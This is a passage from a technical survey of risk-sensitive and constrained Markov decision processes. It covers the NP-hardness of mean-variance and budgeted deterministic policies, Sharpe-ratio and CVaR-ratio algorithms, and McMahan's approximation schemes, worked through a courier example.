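In *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, Mannor and Tsitsiklis show that even deciding whether a zero-variance policy exists is NP-hard. Their proof starts from the problem of splitting a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. They build an MDP that, half of the time, ends immediately with a total reward of 0. Otherwise, the agent passes through one state for each number and chooses whether to gain or lose that amount. The variance is zero only if the gains and losses cancel, so a zero-variance policy gives a valid split. Such a policy exists for 1, 2 and 3, because 1 + 2 = 3, but not for 1, 2 and 4.

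The same proof applies to the Sharpe ratio of the total. If we add a fixed payment of 1 to every run, a valid split gives a total of exactly 1 every time, so the ratio is infinite. Without a valid split, every policy has a finite ratio.

The problem is strongly NP-hard when policies can depend only on the time and the current state. Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove this with a logic puzzle in which each clause must contain at least one true statement. The agent starts at a random clause and picks one of its statements, which earns 1 or −1. It then moves to a state for that statement's variable, where it must cancel what it earned. Several clauses can lead to the same variable, and an agent without memory has to act the same way each time, so its action gives the variable a single truth value. An agent that remembered its last reward could always cancel it.

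If rewards are integers between -K and K and a run has T steps, the running total can take at most 2KT + 1 values. Adding this total to the state makes its mean and the mean of its square linear in the occupancy measure over the enlarged state. Mannor and Tsitsiklis use this to find zero-variance policies and to approximate the best trade-off between mean and variance. The running time is polynomial in K, but not in the number of digits of K.

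Later work found that an objective with a variance penalty can be even harder to optimise. *The variance-penalized stochastic shortest path problem* (Piribauer, Sankur and Baier, 2022) studies how to maximise the mean minus λ times the variance of the total reward collected before reaching a goal, without a fixed limit on the number of steps. It proves that deciding whether some policy reaches a given score is EXPTIME-hard, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time in every case. But it also shows how to find, in polynomial time, the policy with the least variance among those with the highest mean.

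| Variance of | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| single rewards | Can the variance be zero? | polynomial time |
| single rewards | Can the mean be at least u and the variance at most v? | in NP, with a polynomial-time approximation |
| the total | Can the variance be zero? | NP-hard |
| the total | Can the mean minus λ times the variance reach a given score? | EXPTIME-hard, for non-negative rewards |

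The first two results come from Brázdil and colleagues. In their setting, a policy may need both randomisation and memory to meet a mean target and a variance limit at the same time.

### Policies that avoid further reward

Piribauer and colleagues also show that, once a run has collected enough reward, every optimal policy for their objective minimises the reward still to come. If a run has collected W and the mean over all runs is μ, a small extra reward in that run raises the mean by m, the extra reward times the run's probability, and raises the variance by about 2(W − μ)m. The penalty, λ times the variance, grows by more than the mean does when W is more than 1/(2λ) above μ. With λ = 0.1, extra reward lowers the score in any run that is already more than 5 above the mean.

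Baier, Piribauer and Starke (2024), in *Risk-averse optimization of total rewards in Markovian models using deviation measures*, look for a penalty without this flaw. The semi-variance, which counts only outcomes below the mean, still has it for every penalty weight in some MDPs. When a run above the mean earns more, the mean rises and the runs below it fall further short. If the mean rises by m, the semi-variance rises by about 2m times the average shortfall, and that shortfall can be arbitrarily large.

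The mean absolute deviation, E|W − μ|, works better. It equals twice the average shortfall below the mean. If the mean rises by m, the average shortfall rises by at most m, so the deviation rises by at most 2m. With a penalty weight of ½ or less, extra reward in a lucky run therefore never lowers the score. Baier and colleagues prove that optimal policies then maximise reward once the total is high enough, and that ½ is the largest weight for which this always holds. But optimal policies may need to randomise, and comparing the score with a threshold is NP-hard even when the agent has no choices.

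A simpler option is to penalise outcomes below a fixed target t. Since t doesn't depend on the policy, dynamic programming works once the state includes the running total, and a deterministic policy is optimal.

### From the Sharpe ratio to a mean of squares

The steady-state variance is much easier to handle, and Ma and colleagues find the policy with the best Sharpe ratio by using three nested loops. The outer loop is Dinkelbach iteration, after they rewrite the ratio in two steps. First, they square it, which replaces the standard deviation with the variance ζ. Second, they use the fact that η² = E[r²] − ζ, where E[r²] is the long-run average of the squared reward. This gives

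E[r²]/ζ = 1 + η²/ζ.

So their κ is one plus the squared Sharpe ratio. For a given κ, the outer loop must maximise E[r²] − κζ, which they call the mean-squared-variance problem. Here the unknown mean appears only in ζ.

For the courier, the outer loop takes three rounds:

| κ | Best policy | Its E[r²] − κζ | New κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | fast-fast | 62.5 | 10 |
| 10 | careful-fast | 18 | 82 |
| 82 | careful-fast | 0 | 82 |

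The final κ of 82 corresponds to a Sharpe ratio of √81 = 9.

Some deterministic policy is optimal in every round. In terms of the occupancy measure, the objective is

(1 − κ) Σ r(s, a)² x(s, a) + κ (Σ r(s, a) x(s, a))².

The first term is linear and the second is a non-negative multiple of a square, so the expression is convex in x. A convex function on a polytope reaches its maximum at a corner, and the corners are the deterministic policies. Intuitively, mixing two policies with different means adds variance. Halfway between careful-careful and careful-fast, the variance is 1.19, higher than that of either policy alone (1 and 0.25).

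A limit on the variance changes this. Mannor and Tsitsiklis give an example with one decision, where one action always earns 0 and the other has a mean and variance of 1. If the variance may be at most 0.5, a deterministic agent must choose the first action and earn nothing. An agent that picks the second action with probability 0.29 meets the limit and earns 0.29 on average.

### Guessing the mean

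The middle loop replaces the unknown mean η with a guess y, the "pseudo mean". The inner loop then solves an ordinary MDP in which each action has reward

r(s, a)² − κ(r(s, a) − y)².

Measuring deviations from the guess y instead of the mean η adds (y − η)² to the variance. Solving the ordinary MDP therefore maximises the true objective minus κ(y − η)², which penalises policies whose mean is far from y.

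One could start with any y, solve the MDP, set y to the mean of the resulting policy, and repeat. Xia used this kind of iteration in earlier work, but it guarantees only a local optimum. In the courier's second round, κ is 10 and the current policy is fast-fast, with a mean of 7.5. At y = 7.5, fast-fast is again the best policy. Its true objective is 0, so the outer loop would stop at a Sharpe ratio of 3 and never find the policy with a ratio of 9.

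Xia and Ma (2023), in *Global Algorithms for Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, found a way to avoid this for the mean minus a multiple of the variance, and Ma and colleagues use it here. Suppose policy π is optimal for the MDP with a guess of y. Any policy whose mean is at least as close to y has the same penalty or a smaller one, but not a higher penalized objective, so its true objective can't be higher than π's. If π's mean is a distance c from y, solving that one MDP therefore rules out any better policy with a mean between y − c and y + c.

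The middle loop begins with the range from the smallest to the largest single reward, which must contain every policy's mean. It solves the MDP at the midpoint, removes the interval that the winner covers, and continues with the midpoint of a remaining interval until nothing is left. For the courier at κ = 10, this takes three guesses:

| Guess y | A careful | A fast | B careful | B fast | Best policy | Means covered |
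|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −24 | −60 | −156 | 15 | careful-fast | 4.5 to 7.5 |
| 8.75 | −209.6 | 84.4 | −451.6 | −115.6 | fast-fast | 7.5 to 10 |
| 3.25 | 10.4 | −355.6 | −11.6 | −5.6 | careful-fast | 2 to 4.5 |

The intervals cover the whole range from 2 to 10, so the better of the two winners is the best policy overall. Careful-fast has a true objective of 18 and fast-fast has 0.

The covering step always ends because each solve either finds a new policy or removes an interval. Xia and Ma show that it takes at most 2N + 1 solves for N deterministic policies. They tested it on an inventory problem with room for four items, where lower scores are better. Their method covered the range in six solves and found the best score, 4.5, while the older iteration sometimes stopped at 5.38 or 6.38. The number of local optima grew with inventory size and the weight on variance.

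### The assumptions about sign and zero variance

Squaring the ratio removes its sign, so a Sharpe ratio of −5 would look better than one of 3. Ma and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the best ratio is larger in absolute value than any negative one.

The squared ratio of a zero-variance policy would be infinite unless its excess reward is zero. The method instead assigns such policies a very large variance, but the inner MDP can't apply this rule because it uses only the rewards of single actions. For example, a policy that always earns 1 less than the best riskless return has E[r²] − κζ = 1 for every κ. The covering step could then keep this policy and discard a good one, so it is safer to remove such policies beforehand.

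### Experiments with the three loops

Ma and colleagues first tested the method on an MDP with three states and three actions in each, so there were 27 deterministic policies. In the first round, with κ = 0, the method found a policy with rewards of 9, 5 and 4 in the three states and a κ of 8.89. In the second round it found one with rewards of 5, 5 and 4 and a κ of 99, and the third round confirmed that this policy was optimal. From the first policy to the second, the Sharpe ratio rose from 2.8 to 9.9, while the mean reward fell from 6.2 to 4.7.

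This required solving 17 ordinary MDPs. An improved version needed nine because it moves to a higher κ as soon as it finds a policy with a better ratio, without finishing the current covering. The last round still took seven solves in both versions. The first solve returned the best policy, and the other six were needed to prove that no other policy was better.

The improved version has a second shortcut, which never helped in this example. If some policy scores v > 0 at the current κ, the algorithm discards all policies whose mean is at most √(v/κ) in size. When κ is at least 1, no policy can score more than the square of its mean, so the algorithm could use the higher cutoff √v. For the courier at κ = 10, this would raise the cutoff from 1.3 to 4.2.

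They then generated random MDPs with as many actions as states and counted the ordinary MDPs solved, averaged over 30 trials for each size:

| States (and actions) | Original version | Improved version | Worst-case bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21 | 13 | 1,540 |
| 10 | 144 | 93 | 2 × 10²⁰ |
| 30 | 900 | 406 | 8 × 10⁸⁸ |
| 50 | 2,114 | 950 | 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ |
| 100 | 7,008 | 3,140 | 2 × 10⁴⁰⁰ |

The bound is (N + 1)(2N + 1) for N deterministic policies, so it is worse than trying every policy. The actual counts are far smaller. Going from 10 to 100 states multiplies the original version's count by 49, so the count grows roughly as n^1.7 with the number of states n, faster than the "almost linear" growth Ma and colleagues describe.

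These results are encouraging, but MDPs with 100 states are small, and random ones may be easier than those designed to be difficult. The method also requires a known model, and nobody has proved a polynomial bound on the number of solves it needs.

The main advantage of Ma and colleagues' method is that it guarantees a globally optimal policy, which they describe as a first for a method based on dynamic programming. They say that a linear-programming method by Sobel (1985) and a policy-gradient method by Tamar and colleagues (2012) guarantee only local optima for the Sharpe ratio.

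### The Sharpe ratio on a frontier

The steady-state Sharpe ratio is also a special case of R/D^ω. Let S be the Sharpe ratio. Dividing the mean reward by the square root of the mean squared reward gives

η/√E[r²] = S/√(1 + S²),

which rises whenever S rises. So maximising the Sharpe ratio is the same as maximising R/D^ω with ω = ½ and r² as the harm cost. The frontier search therefore applies, provided that some policy has a positive mean and every policy has a positive mean squared reward.

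For the courier, the frontier of mean reward against mean squared reward consists of careful-careful, careful-fast and fast-fast. Their scores are 0.949, 0.994 and 0.949, so careful-fast is again the best. Finding this frontier by repeatedly maximising r − λr² requires solving five ordinary MDPs, compared with 11 for the original version of the three loops and seven for the improved one.

The inner MDPs of the three loops belong to the same family. For κ above 1 and a positive y, maximising r² − κ(r − y)² gives the same policies as maximising r − λr² with λ = (κ − 1)/(2κy). When κ is large, changing it hardly affects λ, which is why the second and third rounds of the three-state experiment produced the same seven policies in the same order.

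The frontier also keeps the sign of the ratio. A policy with a constant negative excess reward scores −1, the lowest possible score, so it can't displace a good policy. But the frontier may have very many corners, so this approach doesn't give a polynomial bound either.

### The Sharpe ratio of a total

Xia and Yu (2025), in *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, maximise the mean minus a multiple of the variance of the total over a fixed number of steps. They use a pseudo mean, y, and a state that includes the running total, and prove that some deterministic policy that uses the history is optimal. Their algorithm updates y to the mean of the latest policy, so it generally reaches only a local optimum. It found the global optimum in their investment and queueing tests, but only local optima in their inventory test.

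Ma and colleagues leave the Sharpe ratio of the total to future work. Their covering argument would still hold on the enlarged state, because it uses only the fact that a wrong guess adds (y − η)² to the variance. The frontier search also works with the total W in place of r. The problem remains NP-hard, because the number of possible running totals can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

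### Ratios built on CVaR

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average harm in the worst share δ of cases, also becomes simple once we fix the threshold u in its formula. For the long-run reward of a single step, *Burning RED* (2024) notes that standard MDP methods can then solve the remaining problem. Xia and Ma point out that the pseudo mean y plays the same role for the variance as u does for CVaR.

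This lets us maximise mean reward divided by the CVaR of harm in a single step. For a fixed u, the denominator is the expected value of

u + (d(s, a) − u)₊/δ,

so we have an ordinary reward-to-risk ratio with a new harm cost. The best u is always one of the original harm costs. We can therefore solve one ordinary ratio problem for each of them and keep the best result, as long as the best policy has positive reward and every policy has positive CVaR.

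For the courier with δ = 20%, there are four values to try:

| u | New harm costs (A careful, A fast, B careful, B fast) | Best policy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 11, 6, 26 | careful-careful | 0.86 |
| 2 | 2, 7, 2, 22 | careful-careful | 1.50 |
| 3 | 3, 3, 3, 18 | fast-careful | **2.00** |
| 6 | 6, 6, 6, 6 | fast-fast | 1.25 |

Fast-careful is the best policy, with a reward of 6 and a CVaR of 3. Each row has a deterministic optimum, so the ratio also has one.

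The Rachev ratio is harder because its numerator is also a CVaR. We want to maximise the numerator, but its formula is a minimum over a threshold, so we can't choose the threshold and the policy in a single maximisation. Ma and colleagues list this ratio as another topic for future work.

For the CVaR of a total return, the state must again include the running total. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) proves that searching over a grid of starting values for this total then gets close to the best CVaR. A ratio with this CVaR in the denominator reduces to ordinary ratio problems as before, but on the larger state space.

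Replacing the running total with a remaining risk level doesn't give a single policy that is optimal for every starting risk level. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives an example with starting levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. All three optimal policies reach the same state with a remaining level of 0.5, but each must take a different action there.

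The running total also makes learning harder. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) points out that every reward in the enlarged MDP is zero until the end of the run, so the agent gets no feedback on its steps until then.

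## Deterministic policies under a binding risk budget

A binding risk budget usually makes the best policy random in one state. If we forbid randomization, the courier earns 6 instead of 6.375 with b = 3, and 3 instead of 4.5 with b = 2. The courier has only four deterministic policies to compare, but in larger problems, finding the best deterministic policy within a budget is NP-hard.

### Reasons to forbid randomisation

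Deterministic policies are predictable and easy to implement, and they help several agents coordinate. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, illustrates the unpredictability of stochastic policies with a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki (2022), in *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, require determinism so that people can explain what a robot does.

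Determinism also makes audits easier, because an inspector who recreates a situation sees the same action every time. If the courier is instead supposed to do job B fast 25% of the time, the inspector has to watch many jobs, and even after 100 the observed share is typically off by about four percentage points.

A third reason is that a coin toss leaves customers' safety to chance. Two customers with identical orders get different levels of risk, for no reason that could be given to them. One can also argue that tossing a coin is fairer, because fast-careful always puts the extra risk on job A's customers and a coin toss would at least spread it.

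An agent with memory can sometimes avoid both the coin and the loss of reward. If the courier works forever, it can do every fourth job B fast, which gives the same long-run reward and risk as the coin. This policy is repeatable, but it still treats identical jobs differently. Some results below are about stationary deterministic policies, which have no memory, and others allow memory.

With a single budget on expected harm, requiring a deterministic policy often loses little reward. The best randomised policy mixes two deterministic policies that differ in only one state, and the less risky of the two fits the budget. Always choosing the safer action in that state therefore loses at most the difference in reward between the two policies. This is probably good enough if there are hundreds of states and none of them matters much, but it can lose a lot of reward if the agent decides on its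 whole plan in that state.

### A knapsack inside the MDP

In the knapsack problem, we choose items with the highest total value within a weight limit. We can write this as a constrained MDP. The agent passes through n states in a fixed order. In state i, it either takes a job with reward vᵢ and risk wᵢ, or skips it for no reward and no risk. The total risk must be at most b. A deterministic policy is then a choice of which jobs to take.

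Suppose there are three jobs and b = 10:

| Job | Reward | Risk | Reward per unit of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 6 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 1.00 |

If the agent can randomise, this is the fractional knapsack problem, which is easy to solve by taking jobs in decreasing order of reward per unit of risk until the budget runs out. The agent takes job 1 and uses the remaining 4 units of risk to take job 2 with probability 0.8. Its expected reward is 7 + 0.8 × 5 = 11.

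Without randomisation, the same rule selects job 1, which leaves too little of the risk budget for another job, so the total reward is 7. The best choice is jobs 2 and 3, which earn 10. This choice leaves out the job with the best ratio, so we can't find it by ranking the jobs one at a time.

This policy also lies below the reward-risk frontier, which reaches a reward of 11 at a risk of 10. No penalty λ makes it optimal, and a search along the frontier does not find it.

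The problem is NP-hard. If every job's reward equals its risk and b is half the total risk, the agent can earn exactly b only if some of the risks add up to half the total. A fast algorithm for the best deterministic policy would therefore determine whether a set of numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums, the same NP-hard problem that Mannor and Tsitsiklis used for zero variance. Memory doesn't help, because nothing in the chain is random.

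However, this type of hardness arises only when the numbers are large. If all risks are whole numbers, we can add the remaining budget to the state and solve the chain by dynamic programming in about nb steps. This is fast when b = 10 but infeasible when b has 30 digits. Approximation methods round the numbers to reduce the number of steps.

### Hardness without large numbers

In *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles*, Feinberg (2000) gave a different proof of NP-hardness for stationary policies in discounted problems. The proof shows that a special case of these problems is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which asks whether a round trip can visit every place in a network exactly once.

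Suppose an agent starts at one of n places and receives a reward of 1 and a harm of 1 each time it is at that place. The other places have no reward or harm. A stationary deterministic agent always leaves a place by the same road, so it either returns to the start every k steps, for some k up to n, or never returns. If it returns every k steps, its discounted reward and harm are both 1/(1 − γᵏ). Set the harm budget to 1/(1 − γⁿ). Returning sooner than every n steps exceeds the budget, and never returning earns a reward of only 1. The agent can therefore earn a reward equal to the budget only by making a round trip through all n places.

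This case remains hard even if we accept an approximate answer. With γ = 1 − 1/n and at least six places, the two possible rewards differ by more than 0.5. We could therefore use an algorithm that stays within the budget and comes within 0.5 of the best reward to determine whether a round trip exists.

Other versions of the problem are hard too. *Simple Strategies in Multi-Objective MDPs* (Delgrange, Katoen and colleagues, 2019) proves that it is NP-complete to check whether a stationary deterministic policy can reach given levels of two expected rewards. This means that the problem is NP-hard, but a proposed solution can be checked quickly. *On Minimizing Total Discounted Cost in MDPs* (2021) proves the same for maximising the probability of reaching a target within a limit on discounted cost.

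With one budget on expected harm, we can at least find a policy that meets the budget, if one exists, by minimising the harm. With two budgets, even finding a deterministic policy that meets both is NP-hard. Suppose each of the robot's jobs wears out either its left or its right wheel, by an amount that depends on the job, and the robot chooses the wheel. If each wheel's budget is half the total wear, the robot again has to split the jobs into two groups with equal total wear. Choosing the wheel by a fair coin toss for each job would meet both budgets on average.

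### Exact solutions with mixed-integer programs

A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. To rule out randomisation, we add a variable z(s, a) to the linear program over occupancy measures for each action in each state. It is 1 if the policy takes that action and 0 otherwise. The extra conditions are

Σₐ z(s, a) = 1 for every state s, and x(s, a) ≤ M z(s, a),

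where M is at least as large as any entry of x can be, such as 1/(1 − γ) in a discounted problem. If z(s, a) is 0, then x(s, a) must be 0 too, so only one action per state remains.

Dolgov and Durfee (2005), in *Stationary Deterministic Policies for Constrained MDPs*, reduce the problem to a mixed-integer program. Their method also allows several discount factors, each with its own occupancy measure. For randomised policies, requiring all these measures to come from the same policy adds a nonlinear constraint. If the policy is deterministic, the measures can share the same z, which keeps the program linear.

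Solvers usually combine linear programs with a search. For the courier with b = 3, the solver first lets z take any value between 0 and 1 and finds the randomised optimum of 6.375, with z = 0.25 for doing job B fast. It then tries both whole-number values. If B is fast, the risk is at least 3.5, which exceeds the budget. If B is careful, the best reward is 6. So 6 is the highest reward a deterministic policy can earn within the budget, and the solver has proved this without listing all four policies.

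This can still take exponential time, because the solver may have to branch on every state. But the linear program gives an upper bound throughout the search, so if we stop early, we know how far the best policy found so far can be from the optimum.

### Demanding reward instead of limiting risk

McMahan's polynomial-time algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the best deterministic policy without exceeding the budget. It sets in advance how much reward each branch must yield, so that dynamic programming can plan the branches separately.

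The original problem is to maximise reward within a risk budget b. The first step is to reverse it. For each reward level v, we find the lowest risk at which the agent can earn at least v. The answer to the original problem is the largest v whose lowest risk is within b.

**Step 2: add the demand to the state.** In state s with a demand of v, the agent chooses an action a and a new demand v(s′) for every possible next state. These must satisfy

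r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ≥ v.

If every next state meets its own demand, this state meets the demand v. The remaining task is to minimise expected harm, which is additive, so the Bellman equation applies.

For the courier, we treat the coin flip as the first step, so the demands for the two jobs must average at least v. Job A can yield a reward of 4 at a risk of 1 or a reward of 10 at a risk of 3. Job B can yield a reward of 2 at a risk of 2 or a reward of 5 at a risk of 6.

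| Required reward v | Demand in A | Demand in B | Lowest risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 4.5 | 10 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 10 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 7.5 | 10 | 5 | 4.5 |

With b = 3, the largest reward we can require is 6. The courier then does job A fast because the plan requires 10 there, so it needs no other information about job B.

**Step 3: choose the demands one at a time.** With 20 possible next states and 100 possible demands for each, there are 10⁴⁰ combinations. Choosing the best one is itself a knapsack problem. McMahan handles the next states in sequence and keeps track only of the reward promised so far. For each next state t and each partial sum u, the program computes

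g(t, u) = min over v(t) of { P(t | s, a) C(t, v(t)) + g(t + 1, u + P(t | s, a) v(t)) },

where C(t, v(t)) is the lowest risk of meeting the demand v(t) from state t. After the last next state, g is 0 if the sum reaches v and infinite if it doesn't. With 1,000 possible partial sums, this takes about 20 × 100 × 1,000 = 2 million steps.

**Step 4: round the rewards.** Without rounding, the number of different demands and partial sums can grow exponentially. McMahan rounds both down to multiples of

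δ = ε/(H(S + 1) + 1),

where H is the number of steps in a run and S the number of states. Each step of the run adds at most S + 1 rounding errors, and there is one more at the start, so the total error is at most ε.

Rounding down makes the demands slightly easier to meet, so the lowest risk cannot rise and the resulting policy stays within the budget. This is why McMahan rounds rewards rather than risks.

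### What the scheme guarantees

For any ε > 0, the scheme either correctly reports that no policy fits the budget or finds a deterministic policy that fits it and earns at most ε less than the best one. With A actions and rewards of size at most r, the running time is on the order of

H⁷S⁵A r³/ε³.

The running time is polynomial in the size of the problem and in 1/ε, provided r isn't exponentially large. If all rewards are non-negative, a second version rounds to powers of a number slightly above 1. It guarantees at least 1 − ε times the best reward, and its running time depends only logarithmically on the range of the rewards and on the smallest transition probability.

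McMahan notes that such conditions on the rewards are unavoidable. If an algorithm could always come within 1 of the optimum in polynomial time, however large the rewards, we could multiply the values in a knapsack problem by a million and solve it almost exactly.

Three kinds of constraint are possible, but only one at a time:

- The expected total harm is at most b.
- The total harm is at most b in every run that can occur, which McMahan calls an almost-sure constraint.
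- The total harm so far is at most b after every step of every such run, an anytime constraint. This is stricter if later steps can lower the total, as refuelling does for fuel use.

For the second and third kinds, step 3 uses the maximum over the possible next states instead of the average. The method doesn't work for chance constraints. With a strict limit, the chance-constrained problem cannot be approximated in polynomial time unless P = NP.

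The policies from this scheme need memory because the agent carries its current demand from step to step and may act differently in the same state if the demand is different. The scheme therefore doesn't contradict the round-trip example, where finding even a roughly optimal memoryless policy is hard.

The running time is polynomial but large. With 10 steps, 20 states, two actions, rewards up to 10 and ε = 1, the formula gives about 6 × 10¹⁶ operations, far fewer than the roughly 10⁶⁰ deterministic policies that depend only on the step and the state, but still too many in practice. The formula is a worst-case bound, and McMahan mentions a faster version, but the result matters mainly because it shows that a polynomial running time is possible. For a problem of this size, a mixed-integer program seems more practical.

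### Full reward with a slightly exceeded budget

McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, reverses the roles of reward and risk. The state now carries a remaining risk budget, and the agent divides it among the possible next states:

d(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s′) ≤ b.

In Haviv's example, this means allowing 20% of the time in bad states after one result of the coin flip and 5% after the other, for an average of 12.5%. The method again chooses these numbers one next state at a time, but it rounds the risks and relaxes the limits slightly so that rounding never excludes a policy that fits the true budget.

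The resulting policy earns at least as much reward as the best deterministic policy within the budget, but it may exceed the budget by up to ε. McMahan calls this a (0, ε)-bicriteria guarantee, where 0 bounds the loss of reward and ε bounds the excess risk.

| | 2024 scheme | 2025 scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Added to the state | reward still required | risk still allowed |
| Reward | at most ε below the best | at least the best |
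| Risk | within the budget | at most ε above the budget |
| Constraints | one, on expected, almost-sure or anytime harm | any fixed number of different types, including chance constraints |
| Time with one constraint | H⁷S⁵A r³/ε³ | H⁷S⁶A c³/ε³ |

Here c is the difference between the largest and smallest harm cost, which must not be exponentially large.

McMahan's example is a self-driving car that should take the fastest route subject to an anytime constraint on fuel, a budget on expected CO₂ emissions and a chance constraint on wear. Previously, no polynomial-time method with a guarantee existed for such mixtures, for chance constraints, or for deterministic policies with several expected-harm budgets. But each constraint raises the exponents in the running time, which grows as H¹⁹S¹⁴/ε⁹ with three constraints. For chance constraints, S also includes the extra states needed to track the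 harm so far.

Exceeding the budget slightly can change the reward a lot. With b = 2.4 and ε = 0.1, the method may return fast-careful, which has a risk of 2.5 and earns 6, while the best deterministic policy within the budget earns only 3. If the budget is a legal limit, we can run the method with a budget of b − ε so that the policy's risk never exceeds b. But if the limit is 2.5, this guarantees the courier only 3, the best reward for a budget of 2.4, even though fast-careful meets the limit and earns 6.

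McMahan also shows that two limitations of the guarantee are unavoidable unless P = NP. Some excess over the budgets is necessary in general, because with two or more constraints it is NP-hard even to find a deterministic policy that meets them exactly. The number of constraints must also stay fixed, because if it grows like some root of the problem size, finding a policy that exceeds the budgets by at most ε is NP-hard for every ε > 0. These results don't show that the exponents in the running time are the smallest possible.

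The condition on the size of the harm costs comes from *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023), in which McMahan and Zhu had already found policies with the best reward and an excess of at most ε for anytime constraints. For one constraint, their method takes time on the order of H⁵S²A c²/ε², where c is now the largest harm cost. It is faster because an anytime constraint applies to each run separately, so the agent only has to track its harm so far and doesn't have to divide a budget among branches.

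An early version of the 2025 paper also reports a test on knapsack problems. The method was faster than a textbook approximation and almost always kept to the budget, while the textbook method always did. The paper gives no figures for this test.

### A failure limit from every state

The budgets so far apply only at the start of a run, so an agent may enter a very dangerous state as long as it does so rarely. Lee and colleagues want a stronger condition, under which the probability of ever reaching a failure state should be at most θ from every state. If no action in a state meets this limit, the agent should choose the least dangerous one. They look for a stationary deterministic policy that earns the most reward under this condition.

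An obvious method estimates the failure probability of each action, discards the actions above θ, picks the best remaining one and repeats. Lee and colleagues show that this method may never converge. In their example, the agent starts in state 1 and can go left or right. Going left leads to a hazard with probability 0.7 and to state 2 with probability 0.3, and going right reverses these probabilities. In state 2, the agent has no choice of action, and it reaches the goal with probability 0.3 or returns to state 1 with probability 0.7. Each step gives a reward of −1, so the agent maximizes its total reward by ending the run quickly, even in the hazard. The limit θ is 0.85.

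Suppose the current policy goes right. The method estimates the risk of going left once and right afterwards as 0.82, which is within the limit, so it switches to left. But always going left has a risk of 0.89, so the method switches back to right, and the cycle repeats forever. The same happens for every limit between about 0.824 and 0.886.

The estimate of 0.82 is correct for an agent that goes left only once. But a stationary agent that goes left now will go left again whenever it returns to state 1, which happens 21% of the time. Policy iteration works for plain reward because an action that improves the reward when taken once also improves it when repeated. This reasoning fails for a safety limit, since an action that is safe when taken once can be unsafe when repeated.

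Other kinds of policy can do better in this example. The last column gives the expected number of steps with a discount factor of 0.95, so lower is better:

| Policy in state 1 | Failure probability | Discounted steps |
|---|---|---|
| always right | 0.588 | 2.99 |
| left the first time, then right | 0.824 | 1.85 |
| left with probability 0.82 | 0.850 | 1.76 |
| always left | 0.886 | 1.59 |

Always going right is the only stationary deterministic policy that meets the limit, and it takes much longer than the two alternatives that use memory or randomization.

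### Recursive constraints

Lee and colleagues stop the alternation by permanently barring an action in any state where it has exceeded the limit. In the example, left exceeds the limit on its second test, so the policy stays at right from then on.

This works if every test uses accurate probabilities, but a learning agent starts with arbitrary estimates, and one bad early estimate could rule out a good action permanently. The agent therefore repeats the test over longer and longer horizons rather than after each round of learning. The first test uses the probability of failing within one step, which doesn't depend on the policy. The next uses two steps, and so on up to N, with the policy from the previous test determining the later actions. An action remains available only if it has passed every test so far.

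In the example, *left* has a failure probability of 0.7 within one or two steps and 0.847 within three or four, so it passes the first four tests. Its estimated failure probability within five steps is 0.7 + 0.21 × 0.847 ≈ 0.878, so it fails the fifth test and is removed. Since the set of available actions can only shrink, it must eventually stop changing.

To save computation, the method reuses the estimate from the previous horizon instead of evaluating the new policy from scratch. This usually overestimates the risk, so the policy tends to be too cautious.

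One comparison of the two methods uses a grid with a cliff, where the agent moves in its chosen direction half of the time and in a random direction otherwise. For a wide range of limits around 0.8, the simple method wrongly classified its policy as safe, and its values had not converged after 50 rounds. With recursive constraints, a horizon of 15 and 15 rounds, the values converged and the policies met the limit. The evidence comes from one small environment, without a proof that the policies are close to optimal.

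In *Uniformly constrained reinforcement learning* (2023), the same three researchers define an update that is provably stable and meets some of their requirements, but it produces more cautious policies than recursive constraints do. They therefore relax it with a heuristic, adaptive hysteresis, which is less cautious than either earlier method and is also stable in the example. *Approximate Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming with Uniform Feasibility and Optimality* (Chang, 2023) studies a related problem with a limit on discounted cost and derives a dynamic programming equation that links that problem to smaller constrained problems of the same kind.

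### Ratio, budget and determinism together

Maximising R/D becomes hard only when we add a risk budget and require a deterministic policy. Without a budget, some deterministic policy maximises R/D, and Dinkelbach iteration finds it by solving ordinary MDPs. With a budget, we can find the best policy by solving one linear program if we allow randomisation.

To prove this, take the chain of jobs in which every reward equals its risk, and add one unit of unavoidable risk. If the agent takes jobs with a total risk of W, its ratio is W/(1 + W), which rises with W. If the budget is 1 plus half the total risk of all jobs, the agent maximises the ratio by getting W as close as possible to half that total without exceeding it. Checking whether W can equal half the total is again the problem of splitting numbers into two groups with equal sums, so maximising the ratio is NP-hard.

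It therefore helps to find the policy with the best ratio first, ignoring the budget. If that policy fits the budget, as fast-careful does for b = 3, it is also the best within the budget. If it doesn't fit, the problem for randomised policies becomes maximising reward within the budget, but a deterministic policy that does this may not have the best ratio. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 2 at a risk of 1 and has two optional jobs. The first adds 7 to the reward and 2 to the risk, and the second adds 1 to each. With b = 2.5, only the second job fits. Taking it gives the most reward, 3, but lowers the ratio from 2 to 1.5.

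None of these published guarantees covers deterministic policies with a ratio objective and a risk budget. Both of McMahan's results are for expected reward, and the guarantees for ratios either have no budget or allow randomisation. However, we can combine existing methods in two ways.

To find the best stationary deterministic policy exactly, we can add the variables z(s, a) to the Charnes-Cooper program. That program uses y = x/D, so the new condition is y(s, a) ≤ M z(s, a)/D₀, where D₀ > 0 is a lower bound on the risk of every policy. The result is a mixed-integer program, which may take exponential time to solve.

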